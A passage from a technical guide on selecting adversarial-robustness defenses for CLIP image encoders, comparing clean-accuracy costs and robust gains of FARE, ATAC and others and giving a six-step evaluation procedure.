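With the ViT-L/14 figures, FARE loses 12.0 points of clean accuracy and gains 32.4 points of robust accuracy, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than 27% of the images are attacked. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the robust gain counts ten times as much and the threshold for a net benefit falls to about 4%.

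For ATAC in the example table, the threshold is 3.5% if no attacker knows about the defense and 28% if all of them do, so the assumption about the attacker matters more than a few points of clean accuracy.

The following order puts the quickest tests first:

1. **Measure clean accuracy on your own images.** Drop any defense that loses more than you can accept, on average or on an important class.
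2. **Measure speed on your own hardware.** If you can afford only one encoder pass per image, the choice is between plain CLIP and a fine-tuned encoder. Five to ten passes allow ATAC, TTC or averaging over a few views. R-TPT, diffusion purification and smoothing need far more.
3. **Decide what the attacker can learn.** Assume knowledge of the defense if its design is public, if outsiders can query the system repeatedly, or if a successful attack would be worth some effort.
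4. **If the attacker may know the defense, start with a fine-tuned encoder.** Add a test-time defense only if the combination beats that encoder under an adaptive attack on your own data.
5. **If you expect only images made in advance against plain CLIP, compare the remaining defenses on such images.** Include targeted attacks and attacks that stop early, since ATAC's accuracy fell sharply under both. Include a fine-tuned encoder and plain averaging over views as well.
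6. **If you need a guarantee, use smoothing.** First check that the radius covers the changes you are worried about. For changes of 1/255 or more to every pixel, the certified results for CLIP are too weak.

If no defense passes the first four steps, plain CLIP remains the most accurate choice on clean images, but its labels shouldn't be used for decisions an attacker would gain from changing.
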